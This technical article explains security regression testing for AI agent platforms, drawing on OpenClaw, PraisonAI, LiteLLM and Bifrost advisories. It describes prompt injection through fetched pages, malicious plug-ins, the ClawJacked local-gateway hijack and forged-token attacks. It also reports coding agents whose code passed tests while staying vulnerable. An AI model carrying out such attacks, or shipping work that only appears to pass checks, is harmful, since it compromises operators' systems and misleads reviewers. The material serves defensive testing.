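# Security regression tests for AI agent platforms that use tools

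## Agent platforms and what a security regression test checks

An agent platform is software that passes messages to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as read a file, run a shell command or send an email. The platform often carries out these requests with all the access its owner has on the machine. A security regression test is an automated check that a protection in such a platform still holds after somebody changes the code, the configuration, a plug-in or the model.

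Much of the public evidence on how these protections fail comes from one project. OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat services such as Telegram or Slack. It came out in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, took its present name at the end of January 2026, and gathered more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Security researchers followed the crowd. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. (An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability, with a CVE or GHSA number to identify it.)

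### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose a user asks the bot, over Telegram, to summarise a web page and save the summary in a file.

The message first reaches the channel adapter, the code that connects the platform to one messaging service. The adapter looks up the sender in an allowlist, identifies the conversation, and queues the message. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security*, most adapters answer an unknown private sender with a pairing code and leave the message unprocessed. Pairing is how the operator, the person who runs the platform and sets its policy, approves a new sender or device. The adapter relies on the messaging service to identify the sender correctly. This check fails when the adapter uses a field that the sender can edit, or accepts a delivery without verifying that it came from the messaging service.

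The next component is the gateway, the central server that authenticates connections and routes messages and tool calls. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, every app or device that connects to it presents an identity and signs a fresh challenge. A new device needs approval before it gets a token for later connections, though the gateway can automatically approve a direct connection from its own machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. The session key selects the conversation but does not authenticate the sender. Typical failures are a connection that gets scopes (named permissions) no operator approved, and code that treats a session key as a credential.

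The platform then assembles a prompt, which according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* contains base instructions, workspace files, the conversation so far, and skills. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, and they have the same standing in the prompt as the operator's own text, whoever wrote them. The model responds with a tool call, here a request to fetch the page. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in a page, email or file as an instruction. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a partial defence, in which the platform wraps outside content in markers and strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. Under the trust model, however, the model comes last, after identity and scope, and designers should assume that someone can manipulate it.

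The platform then turns the model's text into an action. It performs simple calls, such as web fetches, in its own process and sends commands for the host machine back through the gateway to a separate execution process. A plug-in, which is third-party code the platform loads, can inspect each call beforehand and block it, and no other plug-in can lift the block. Errors at this step come from treating the model's arguments as if the operator had typed them. For example, a fetch tool that accepts any address allows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly.

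If the call is a shell command, the execution process compares it with a command allowlist, the list of commands an agent may run without asking the operator, and looks for a recorded approval. The danger is that the checker may identify the command as one program while the shell runs another. By default, OpenClaw runs host commands for a single trusted operator without an approval prompt, and documents this as intended. A test of the command check therefore has to turn the check on first, because a command that runs while the check is off doesn't show that the check is faulty.

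Finally, the command runs either in a Docker container or directly on the host with the user's full access. How well the container isolates the agent depends on its configuration, and exposing too much of the host defeats the isolation. The platform then adds the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats. In the example, the prompt now contains the web page, and the model's next call may be the one the page's author wanted.

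Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that all of these stages run with the same privileges on the host, so nothing inside the platform stops a fault in one stage from affecting the others. The whole system can be unsafe even when each component is correct. Their examples are a parser that drops the model's refusal and a loader that runs a skill's setup code before the permission check.

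### The four parts of a test

A security regression test needs a starting state, an attacker's input, a forbidden effect and a positive control. The public vulnerability database OSV has an entry that illustrates these parts, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. It concerns a tool that lets the model change the platform's own configuration. A guard blocked changes to sensitive settings using a denylist that developers maintained by hand, but the configuration schema, which defines all the settings, grew faster than the denylist. As a result, a manipulated model with access to the tool could make lasting changes to settings for command execution, network behaviour and credential forwarding.

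A test for this flaw starts from a throwaway installation with a known configuration and an agent that is allowed to use the tool. The attacker's input is a call that tries to change one protected setting. The forbidden effect is a change to the stored value. The positive control is a second call through the same tool in the same test, which must succeed in changing a harmless setting.

Testers often leave out the positive control, and without it a test can pass for years while checking nothing. The harmful call may have failed only because the tester misspelled the tool's name or the gateway never started. If the control fails, the run is inconclusive, so a security test needs that verdict as well as pass and fail.

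A test should check for the forbidden effect in files, settings or network traffic, because error messages and agent replies are unreliable evidence. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran complete agent tasks against 52 known vulnerabilities in open-source components. Of these, 51 had a real effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder, but the effect appeared in what the model received in only 32 cases. In the other 19, the surrounding software had redacted or converted the output, or the tool had never reported the effect. A test that checked only what the model received would have passed all 19.

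In the same study, Ji and colleagues ran the vulnerable and corrected versions of each component under equal conditions and compared them. A regression test can be checked in a similar way by running it once against the vulnerable code. If it does not fail there, it has not been shown to detect the flaw.

A regression test stays useful longer if it reads the list of settings from the schema and requires a refusal for every setting that the developers have not explicitly marked as open to the model. It then checks an invariant, a security property that must hold on every code path, and covers each new setting as soon as someone adds it. A test that tries only one protected setting would have kept passing as the schema grew, even after the denylist became incomplete.

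### How it differs from other tests

A functional test checks that permitted actions work. For the configuration tool, it would include only the positive control, so it would have passed the whole time the flaw existed.

In a penetration test, skilled people spend a limited time looking for unknown weaknesses. Their findings describe the build they attacked. Each finding then becomes a regression test that runs on every later build.

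A vulnerability scan searches source code or lists of dependencies for known patterns without carrying out the attack. Generic scanners do poorly on agent platforms. Zhang and colleagues tried two widely used ones on 217 OpenClaw advisories. Semgrep Pro flagged 21.7% and CodeQL's extended security rules flagged 13.8%, even under a generous scoring rule that counted any warning in a file changed by the eventual fix as a hit. Rules written specially for agent platforms raised the figures to 66.8% and 75.1%, but only 6 of the 50 warnings that the team sampled from OpenClaw's June 2026 code were real. A scan can suggest where to write a test, but someone still has to find out what the platform does.

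A model benchmark measures how often attacks succeed against a live model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 406 attack tasks. Each task runs in a containerised copy of a real agent platform planted with canaries, which are unique harmless values whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. Attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the model and platform. Such a rate helps in choosing a model or comparing platforms, but it is awkward as a condition for merging a code change because a move from 22% to 24% may be chance. Checking whether a protected setting changed gives a yes-or-no answer.

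### Why most of these tests need no live model

The attacker's input in the configuration test was a tool call, but real attackers usually can't write tool calls themselves. They put malicious instructions in a web page, and the model makes the call after reading it. The test skips the step of persuading the model by using a mock model, a script that stands in for the language model and returns fixed tool calls. The tester starts a small local server that responds in a model provider's format, points the platform at it, and sends any message. The server replies with the harmful call, which the real platform then handles.

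This is fair because the platform's duty to refuse does not depend on how the model came to make the request. It is also the stricter test. If a live model recognises the trick and declines, the harmful call never reaches the policy check, and the test passes even if a developer has deleted that check. In the benchmark by Niu and colleagues, attacks on OpenClaw succeeded about 70% of the time with GPT-5.4 and about 22% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 (newer models have since replaced both). The platform was the same, so the difference came from the models. Someone testing only with Claude Opus 4.6 would have overestimated how much protection OpenClaw itself provided. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on the platforms without added defences, whichever model was running, because plug-in code runs inside the gateway's own process, where the model's judgement cannot stop it.

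A mock model also returns the same call on every run, so a new failure points to a change in the platform or its set-up. OpenClaw's *Testing* gives this reason for using a mock model to check its chat connections before a release. The project keeps separate suites for live models.

A mock model makes only the tool calls that its author thought of. It can receive the full prompt, so a test can confirm that the platform wrapped a web page in its markers, but the test cannot show whether the markers make a real model less likely to follow malicious instructions in the page. Some attacks also involve no forbidden call, such as a skill whose text gets the agent to persuade its user to install malware. Handling these attacks requires a live model or a different kind of control.

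### What 470 advisories can say about where to test

Suwansathit and colleagues classified the OpenClaw advisories by the part of the platform where the vulnerable operation takes place and by the stage of an attack that the flaw serves. For the attack stages, they adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and added a stage for manipulating what the model reads. For selected cases, they compared the code before and after the patch. The advisories came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 in March and the first half of April. The paper gives totals for both the full set and an earlier snapshot.

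| Part of the platform | February snapshot | To 15 April | Share in April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

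The paper gives counts from two snapshots, February and April, so quoting a number accurately depends on knowing which snapshot it comes from. The detailed case analysis is described as covering all 470 advisories, but its counts come from the February snapshot. For example, 13 of the 35 channel advisories in that analysis (37%) involve letting a sender through based on an editable name. Dividing 13 by the April total of 119 gives 11%, which is meaningless because it mixes the two snapshots.

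In a newer count, Zhang and colleagues collected 602 OpenClaw advisories published up to 15 May and classified the programming error in the 446 whose vulnerable source code they could recover. Authorization bypass was the most common, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) with 31, command injection with 30 and SSRF with 20. These figures count types of error, while the table above lists places, so the two sets can't be added together or converted into each other. Both suggest that the code that decides who may do what is a common source of vulnerabilities.

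A team that has no security tests yet can use the advisory counts to decide where to start. The gateway and the channel adapters account for 240 of the 470 advisories, so tests of who may connect, who may send messages and with which scopes come first. Fifteen channel adapters each had their own check of the sender, which suggests a contract test, one shared suite that every adapter must pass. Most of the command policy advisories stem from one mistaken assumption about reading commands as text, which suggests testing one check with many varied inputs.

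The counts record where researchers looked, so they don't give the chance that a given part will fail. Command policy fell from first place in February to third in April, even though its count rose by 31, because the gateway and channel counts each rose by more than 80. Reporting has also surged. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that GitHub published at most 422 reviewed advisories a month across all software in 2025, and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026.

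The low figure for model context is especially doubtful because OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection that do not bypass a policy, a login or the sandbox, so few such reports could become advisories. Academic research, by contrast, focuses on these attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reports that, of 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, 66% covered prompt injection and similar attacks on the model's input, and 4.7% covered tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

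All the OpenClaw figures describe one project, which grew very fast and had no mature process for handling reports when it began to attract attention. The closest study of wider scope, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They cover 133 packages, from inference engines to agent frameworks, so they don't map well onto the layers of a single platform. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected the security problems that OpenClaw's users and developers described on Reddit and in GitHub issues. Many of those are misconfigurations and deployment failures, which advisories often leave out. A test suite built only from advisories would tend to miss them too, so some tests should start from configurations that operators actually run.

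## PraisonAI: a fix that passed its test and left a second path open

PraisonAI is an open-source Python framework for running teams of agents. Users can give the agents extra tools by putting a Python file in the folder where they start the program. PraisonAI used to load any such file without asking, which ran the code in it. OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) records that anyone who could get a file into that folder, for instance through a shared project or a cloned repository, could run code with all of PraisonAI's access to the machine. The maintainers changed the loader to ignore the file unless the operator has set an environment variable.

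They added this check to two source files but missed a third, which contained an equivalent loader. According to OSV's *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj* (2026), PraisonAI called that loader every time it ran a recipe (a packaged workflow), and by default its server accepted recipes from any GitHub repository. An attacker who used this route didn't need write access to the victim's disk. The flaw is listed separately as CVE-2026-44334, under a title describing it as a bypass of the first patch.

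The missed loader is a sibling path, a different code path to the same protected operation. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested both loaders in three versions of PraisonAI with the opt-in switched off. In the table, VIOLATION means a planted file ran anyway.

| PraisonAI version | Original path (CVE-2026-40287) | Sibling path (CVE-2026-44334) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5.139 | VIOLATION | VIOLATION |
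| 4.6.31 | NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED | VIOLATION |
| 4.6.32 | NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED | NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED |

Someone who replayed the original exploit against 4.6.31 would have seen it fail and concluded that the fix worked, which was true for the path they tested.

The first row is unexpected because the vulnerability record lists 4.5.139 as the version that fixed the original path. Garware unpacked the published packages and found the check in 4.5.140 but not in 4.5.139. A developer who trusted the record and used 4.5.139 as the fixed version would have seen a correct test fail, and might well have changed the test to make it pass.

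### How the test works

Garware starts from the invariant that untrusted tool references must not make PraisonAI load or run local code unless the operator has opted in. An exploit demonstrates one way to break that rule, but the rule covers every loader, including any the exploit's reporter never examined.

Each version of PraisonAI runs in its own Python environment, and the test prints the version that Python imported, since it is easy to load the wrong copy. The test then plants a harmless tool file in the working folder. If PraisonAI runs the file, two markers appear on disk. One shows that the loader reached the file, and the other stands in for the damage an attacker's code would do.

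The test checks the original path by calling the affected loader to replay the trigger from CVE-2026-40287. It checks the sibling path by calling the template loader, which Garware found by reading the source code. Variations on the original exploit would not have exposed this second path, because they would all have reached the same function, which already had a check by then.

CVE-2026-44334 shows why the test relies on markers. The person who reported it ran the attack against a live PraisonAI server and got back an internal server error. The error came from a later step, after the planted code had run inside the server. A test that treated the error as a refusal would have passed.

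Each path also has its own positive control, which is the same call with the opt-in switched on. This time the planted file must run. Garware combines the two results into one of three verdicts:

- INCONCLUSIVE if the control failed, whatever else happened.
- VIOLATION if the control succeeded and the forbidden effect appeared.
- NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED if the control succeeded and the forbidden effect did not appear.

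Under one extra rule for PraisonAI, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE if the loader ran the planted file but the test could not observe the effect.

Without a positive control, a loader that crashed on every call would look fixed. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a Linux kernel fix for CVE-2018-7191 that was meant to reject illegal device names. The developer misread a return value, so the new check also rejected most legal names. Replaying the exploit would have shown the attack blocked, but a positive control with an ordinary device name would have failed immediately.

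The test needs a separate control for each loader. PraisonAI's *Security Environment Variables* lists a different switch for each one. The original loader's switch accepts only "true", while the template loader's also accepts "1", "yes" and "on". A tester who sets both to "1" turns on the template loader and leaves the original one off. If the only control were on the template path, it would succeed, and the tester would accept a clean result for the original path without having shown that the test could reach it.

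Garware also runs every measurement in a new process. Python keeps loaded modules in memory, so loading a file a second time in the same process may not run it again. An opt-in that the control switched on could also still be on when the attack runs. Each run has its own unique token, and a marker counts only if it contains that token. Otherwise, a marker left on disk by an earlier run could be mistaken for a new violation.

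### Breaking the test on purpose

Garware ran the PraisonAI test in fourteen fault-injection scenarios. In twelve of them, he damaged part of the set-up to check that the verdict was still right. The other two left the set-up intact, and the test had to return VIOLATION for vulnerable code and NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED for patched code.

Garware introduced a fault in each of ten more cases, and all ten produced INCONCLUSIVE. For the first six, Garware made the control fail on each path in turn, removed the function under test, raised an unrelated error in the probe, disabled the observer and crashed the subprocess. In the other four, the record of the run was empty, had a true-or-false value of the wrong type, lacked a valid version number, or named an unexpected version.

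The last two scenarios left an old marker on disk. The test ignored it and reported NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED when the path was blocked. When the path was open, the planted file overwrote the marker with the current token, and the test reported VIOLATION.

The per-run token prevents old markers from causing false results. In a separate trial on another framework, Agno, Garware used a marker with a fixed name, and a leftover copy produced a false VIOLATION.

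Anyone writing a security test can reuse at least one of these scenarios in a few minutes by making the positive control fail and checking that the test no longer passes.

### Five more fixes, before and after

Garware then tested five fixes in three other open-source agent frameworks, running the same kind of controlled test on versions from before and after each fix. None of the five involves a sibling path. The probes use different inputs on the path that the advisory reported, so they show only whether that path changed.

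| Framework and component | What must hold | VIOLATION at | NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langroid, file tools (CVE-2026-50181) | Reads and writes stay in the permitted folder | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator (CVE-2026-54769) | An expression cannot reach Python's dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, tool dispatch (CVE-2026-54771) | Only an authorised sender can trigger a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
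| Agno, Python tools (CVE-2026-76832) | Reads stay in the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer (CVE-2026-37007) | Writes stay in the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

Like the PraisonAI markers, the observers are harmless. The expression evaluator test checks whether an expression can reach Python's import function, but never calls it. The tool dispatch test uses a dummy tool that sets a flag in memory when it runs. The attack gives the tool call a forged sender, while the control sends the same call from the model, which is allowed to use the tool. The control worked in both Langroid versions, so the later version's refusal of the attack was specific to the forged sender.

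The expression evaluator also shows why a test has to record its configuration. The flaw appears when the operator turns on a documented trusted mode. Garware found the same behaviour in older Langroid releases that already had fixes for two earlier advisories. Those fixes concerned the default mode, and only the 2026 advisory classed the trusted mode's behaviour as a vulnerability, so Garware seems right not to count this as another incomplete fix.

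In the CrewAI case, the official record points to the code change that fixed the flaw but lists no fixed version. Third-party databases inferred that the flaw affected versions up to 1.10.2rc1, which implied that any later release was safe. But in version 1.11.0, the test still wrote a file outside the target folder. Garware first saw the write refused in 1.11.1, but did not test every pre-release in between and so does not call it the earliest fixed version. A team on 1.11.0 whose dependency scanner used the inferred range would have received no warning.

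### Both tests passed and a third path was open

Both of Garware's PraisonAI tests return NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED at 4.6.32, although that version was still vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes two more functions in the component that generates agents. Both loaded a Python file named in a configuration file without checking the opt-in, and they were not fixed until 4.6.40. Garware mentions another related flaw in that component but did not pursue it because it was unpatched, yet the vulnerability record has listed the fix since July.

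The maintainers had already fixed the same operation three times, in versions 4.5.128, 4.5.139 and 4.6.32, according to the table of fixes in GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2905* (2026) reports that each fix covered only some of the places where PraisonAI loaded code, and that the last two functions had been there throughout. Garware's label NO_VIOLATION_OBSERVED therefore seems wiser than something like "fixed", because the clean results on two paths were accurate but did not establish that the version was safe.

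The study has other limits. Garware picked the frameworks by hand, looking for recent flaws that were easy to rebuild offline, and PraisonAI was the only one in which two paths gave different verdicts at the same version. The study therefore shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is. Garware also ran all the tests and discovered one of the five flaws, the one in Langroid's file tools, which was included only for calibration. The three file tests ran only on Windows, where file paths behave differently than on Linux.

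The PraisonAI tests call the loaders directly instead of going through the server. A direct call could raise a false alarm if the check is in the code that calls the loader. That is unlikely here, because the advisory's reporter went through the server at version 4.6.31 and the planted code ran. For Langroid's evaluator and dispatcher, Garware also sent the attack through the normal message-handling code and got the same verdicts.

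The INCONCLUSIVE rule can also hide a real violation if the control fails for an unrelated reason while the forbidden effect plainly happens. Garware accepts this to avoid false reassurance, but a team guarding a release probably shouldn't. The control is there to help interpret the absence of an effect. If a marker with the current token does appear, something ran that perhaps should not have, and somebody should investigate even if the control failed. The opt-in may have been on by mistake. It is simplest to record the effect and the control separately and let a version through only when the control succeeded and no effect appeared.

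### How common incomplete fixes are

Qi and colleagues give the broadest count. Among 25,113 vulnerabilities with published open-source patches, they found 1,646 with more than one patch and reviewed them by hand. In 641 cases, or 2.6% of all 25,113, an earlier patch had left the flaw partly open. In another 119, a patch introduced a new bug. Most of the rest had several patches for routine reasons, such as a project maintaining several versions at once.

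The 2.6% is probably too low, because it counts only patches listed under the same CVE number, and PraisonAI's missed loaders each got a new number. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of 12% of all security fixes. Its own data come from 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel (Garware mistakenly cites the study as cataloguing thousands). Most of the 26 were found after 50 to 200 days, and one, a misspelled variable name, after 1,564.

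The PraisonAI fix was incomplete for one of the three reasons they identify: the developer understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere. In one kernel case, developers corrected a permissions flaw in several file systems but forgot the one that keeps files in memory. Liu and colleagues searched for such oversights by comparing the patterns of past fixes across 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities, and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. Neither study looks at agent frameworks in particular.

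### Exploit replay and passing tests as judges of a patch

Two 2026 studies of patches written by language models help to show what each half of a test contributes.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested how well models could patch 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. It judged each patch by replaying the exploit, running the project's existing tests, and running the tests the original developers had added with their own fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, since succeeded by newer models, 90.2% of the patches stopped the exploit, but only 60.7% passed the developers' new tests. Of the patches that stopped the exploit, 32.7% failed those new tests. The existing tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad, since 94.6% of the patches passed them.

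The study doesn't show that a third of the patches left a security hole. In its main example, a PHP function crashed when a caller mixed certain types of input. One possible patch rejects all such mixtures. That stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects a combination that PHP is supposed to accept, and the developers' new test catches this. A positive control is meant to catch this kind of overly strict patch. Other patches may have failed for different reasons, and the overall figures don't separate them.

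In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake, accepting code because it works. Across 1,030 runs of seven coding agents, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional checks but was still vulnerable. In one, an agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length limit and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, but the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on the model.

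Software that reads patched code has not been a good substitute for running it, at least in the form Qi and colleagues tried. They trained seven small, specialised vulnerability detectors and used them to classify whether code was still vulnerable after an incomplete fix. Every detector was right less than half the time, often because it produced the same result for the code before, between and after the patches. The team left out large language models because their training data might have included the fixes, so the results don't show how well a current model would do.

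### From an advisory to a set of tests

The PraisonAI history suggests a procedure for turning an advisory into tests.

1. **Write down the invariant without naming a function.** "The tool resolver checks the opt-in" would have been true at 4.6.31. "No local tool file runs without the opt-in" would have been false.
2. **Show that the test fails on the vulnerable version.** Install the published package, confirm which version Python imported, and require VIOLATION. Do this for every path. Garware's sibling test proved itself at 4.5.139 and 4.6.31, which is why its clean result at 4.6.32 means something.
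3. **Show that it passes on the fixed version, with the control succeeding.** If it doesn't, look at the code in the package before changing the test, since the recorded version may be wrong.
4. **List every path to the operation, and give each its own attack and control.** Search the source for every place that performs the operation, then work through the ways a user can trigger it, such as commands, server requests and configuration files.
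5. **Make the list itself a test.** It should fail when somebody adds a place that performs the operation and has no test.

Advisories are not enough for the fourth step. On 30 April PraisonAI extended the opt-in to several more command-line features and, according to its documentation, filed no new advisory. The documentation doesn't give a complete list either. Its list of protected components names some agent generator functions but omits the two that stayed open until version 4.6.40.

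Searching the source can also miss a loader that is written in an unusual way. The planted file writes its marker whichever loader runs it, so a test that starts PraisonAI through each of its normal commands can catch a loader that isn't on the list.

A second incomplete fix in PraisonAI shows how to build the list when the paths are tools. PraisonAI can offer its tools to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An advisory listed four of these tools that accepted a file path without checking that it stayed in a permitted folder. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026), the fix added the check to only three of them. Two neighbouring tools that the advisory did not list had the same fault, and three more elsewhere could open files and send them, or text from them, to an outside service. The fix also did not change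 the shared code that passes arguments to every tool, although the original advisory had identified it as a root cause. Version 4.6.40 fixed the remaining problems.

A test for this flaw can get the list of tools from the running server and try each one that takes a file path. The starting state includes a canary file outside the permitted folder, and the control reads an ordinary file inside that folder. The canary's text must not appear anywhere in the response, including error messages, because one tool leaked fragments of files in its parsing errors. For tools that upload files, the test also needs a stand-in for the outside service to capture what they send.

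The person who reported the incomplete fix recommends that the shared code check all arguments against each tool's declared format. That would cover tools that developers add later, but PraisonAI generates these formats from the tools' function signatures, and a signature may specify only that a path is a string. In that case, a path to someone's private keys would pass the check. The canary test would show whether the recommended fix is enough.

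## LiteLLM: an authentication check that failed open

LiteLLM is an open-source proxy server that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers. It can hold the operator's key for every provider and connect agents to outside tools through MCP. Before version 1.84.0, anyone who could reach its MCP endpoint could open a session with a made-up login token. According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an attacker could then list the configured tools, call them, and reach the services behind them.

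The flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is an example of failing open, which means allowing a request when a check returns an error, is missing or is inconclusive. A system that fails closed refuses the request in those cases.

### How a refused token became a session

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint has its own code for checking logins. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) traces the fault to the two kinds of token that this code accepted in the same header. One was LiteLLM's own key. The other was an OAuth token, which a service such as GitHub issues to give a program limited access to a user's account. LiteLLM would pass the OAuth token on to that service.

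The code first checked the token as a LiteLLM key. If the check failed, it treated the token as one for an outside service, replaced the refusal with an empty authentication object, and let the request continue. It never checked whether the tool server used OAuth.

The key check correctly rejected every made-up token, but the surrounding code ignored the rejection. A unit test of the key check alone would have passed on every affected version, so a regression test has to send a real request to the endpoint.

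The configuration determined what an attacker could reach. Operators can open a tool server to all keys, and Shriki points out that this also gave access to the empty object. If the test installation has no such server, the attacker may open a session but find no tools, and a test based only on tool results will pass. The starting state therefore needs a dummy tool server that is open to all keys, and the test should count an opened session as a violation even if no tool runs.

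In version 1.84.0, the fallback applies only if the operator has configured every target server for OAuth. LiteLLM refuses the request if it cannot work out which server the caller wants. Corgea, a security vendor, describes four regression tests that came with the patch. The first is a positive control, which checks that the fallback still works for an OAuth server. The other three check that it does not work for a server with another login method, for an unknown server, or for a request to several servers where one does not use OAuth.

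The same login code had a second vulnerability. Some URLs have to be public so that clients can find out how to log in. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822*, the code recognised these by looking for a piece of text anywhere in the full URL, including the query string, which callers control. The corrected code checks only the start of the path. The four tests that Corgea describes would have missed this vulnerability because they all concern the fallback.

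### Versions and exploitation

LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0, which its *Release Notes* date to 14 May 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry, *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), on 8 July. On 2 September, more than three months after the fix was released, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* lists it with the six others added that day.

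OSV marks every earlier version as affected because nobody has recorded which version introduced the flaw. The list includes releases from before MCP existed, so a tester who needs a vulnerable version should use a late one, such as 1.83.14.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes what appears to be the same flaw under another number, but recommends upgrading to 1.81.16 or later. If it is the same flaw, then according to the maintainers, a team that upgraded only to 1.81.16 would still be exposed. Running the regression test on 1.81.16 would show whether that version is still vulnerable.

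Wiz, where Shriki works, also reports exploitation against its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. But the sample request in that report went to the endpoint that lists models, and the advisory covers only the MCP endpoint. The request looks more like someone checking whether the server required a login, so CISA's listing is better evidence of exploitation.

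### Bifrost and ClawJacked

Bifrost is another proxy for model providers. JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes CVE-2026-86242. Before version 2.0.0, authentication for Bifrost's management functions was off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could register a plug-in by giving a web address. On some builds, this let attackers run their own code on the server. A test that turns authentication on during set-up would not have found this vulnerability.

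LiteLLM had a similar problem with defaults. Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% either accepted the default master key or required no login. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 servers accepted the default key and that 191 of those required no authentication at all. When no authentication was configured, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. The maintainers have since changed this, but the default key still comes with some installation methods and appears throughout the quickstart guides.

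OpenClaw wrongly treated a connection from the same machine as coming from the operator. Web browsers also run on that machine, and a page from any website can try to open a WebSocket (a lasting two-way connection) to a local port. In the ClawJacked attack, which Oasis Security published in February 2026, a malicious page connected to the gateway this way and guessed its password. The gateway's limit on failed logins did not apply to local connections, so the page could keep guessing. With the password, it could register as a trusted device without a prompt and take control of the agent. Pairing and scopes determine what an approved device may then do.

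### Which credentials to try

In every case, the server, or an outside authentication service that the operator has chosen, must accept the caller's credential before a request reaches a protected function. The tester runs each row of the table as a separate test on every endpoint and every transport (ordinary web requests, event streams and WebSockets).

| Credential | How to prepare it | Positive control |
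| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Leave out the header | The same request with a valid login |
| Empty | Send the header with no value | The same request with a valid login |
| Malformed | Send random text as the token | The same request with a valid login |
| Near match | Copy the opening characters of a valid token and change the rest | The valid token, just beforehand |
| Expired | Issue a token with a short life and let it run out | The same token before it expires |
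| Revoked | Use a token, then revoke it | The same token before revocation |
| For another service | Have a test identity provider issue a genuine token that names a different service | A token from the same provider that names this service |
| Any of these, with the identity store down | Stop the database or identity provider | A valid login before the outage and again after it |

The near match is another LiteLLM flaw, described in GitHub's April advisory *LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM stored the identities of recent callers under the first 20 characters of their tokens. With JWTs, a common token format, those characters are the same for every token that uses the same signing method. An attacker with a forged token could therefore take on the identity of whoever had logged in before. The flaw affected only installations with JWT login switched on, and version 1.83.0 fixed it.

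A test for this flaw has to keep the server running between the valid login and the attack. Garware correctly started a new process for every measurement in the PraisonAI tests, but here a restart would empty the store and hide the flaw. Tests for revoked tokens also have to keep the server running, because it may go on accepting a token it has stored.

The outage test also has a precedent in STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026), which describes an option that let LiteLLM keep serving requests when its key database was unreachable. With the option on, LiteLLM treated a caller with no valid key as the administrator, so an attacker who could also knock out the database could have gained administrator access. The test should therefore cover both settings of the option. An operator may reasonably choose to keep a service running through an outage, but can do so without giving unauthenticated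 callers administrator access.

### When an outside service does the checking

Even in version 1.84.0, LiteLLM lets a made-up token through if the target server uses OAuth, because only the outside service can validate the token. A test that requires LiteLLM to reject every invalid token would report a false positive in this case.

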